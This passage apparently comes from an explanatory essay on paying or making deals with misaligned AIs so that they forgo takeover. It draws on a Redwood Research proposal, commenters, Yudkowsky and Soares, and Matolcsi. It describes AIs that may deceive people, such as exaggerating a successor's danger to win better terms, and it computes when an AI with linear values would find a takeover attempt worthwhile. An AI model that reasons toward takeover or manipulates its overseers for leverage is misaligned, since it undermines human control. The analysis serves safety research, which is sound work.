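Paying present AIs is another alternative, because people can ask them what they want. In a 2025 proposal, Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, considers deals with misaligned AIs that aren't yet capable of taking over. Redwood expects many of them to care mainly about themselves or to be unsure what they would value on reflection. An AI that cares mainly about itself is easier to pay here than from another branch, since people could promise to preserve it and give it resources. One that doesn't yet know what it values could accept resources to use later.

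The proposal also predicts that two misaligned AIs will have different goals if training in effect picks each AI's goals at random from the many that would produce good performance. In that case, interviewing one AI would reveal little about what AIs in other branches want. A commenter on the proposal questioned part of this reasoning, arguing that an AI can be unsure of its own values and still expect other AIs to arrive at the same ones after reflection, as some people expect of humans.

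Another reader worried that an early AI would exaggerate the danger from its successor to get better terms and make people halt progress unnecessarily. Yudkowsky and Soares make a broader objection in *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*. They imagine a lab that has two months before a reckless competitor builds a superintelligence that would destroy both humanity and the lab's own AI. The lab's AI has a strong reason to offer a deal, but the lab can't tell whether the AI would keep its word after becoming superintelligent. The lab also couldn't verify any tools the AI supplied for checking its mind.

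One analogy compares the lab to someone buying a used car for $8,000. If a working car is worth $10,000 to the buyer and a broken one is worth nothing, the car is worth the price only if it has at least an 80% chance of working. But salesmen who notice that the buyer can't tell which cars work will bring out the broken ones.

This objection applies mainly when people hand over power first and wait for the AI to do its part. If a weak AI does checkable work first and gets paid later, people don't need to predict what a superintelligence will do. The AI has to trust people instead, so their record of keeping promises matters. Redwood's proposal suggests that breaking promises to early AIs might also discourage distant civilizations from cooperating with us. A commenter doubted this, arguing that a broken promise is mainly evidence that similar civilizations break theirs too, which does harm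 only if early AIs elsewhere would otherwise have been more willing to trade.

Matolcsi also favours promising planets, or even percentages of the universe, to the AIs that work for people now, to be paid if humanity succeeds. Suppose people promise an AI 1% of the reachable universe for never attempting a takeover, and the AI thinks it has a 90% chance of being paid. If it has linear values, it should attempt a takeover only if its chance of success is above 0.9%. That is about 9,000 times the threshold for the distant payment in the worked example.
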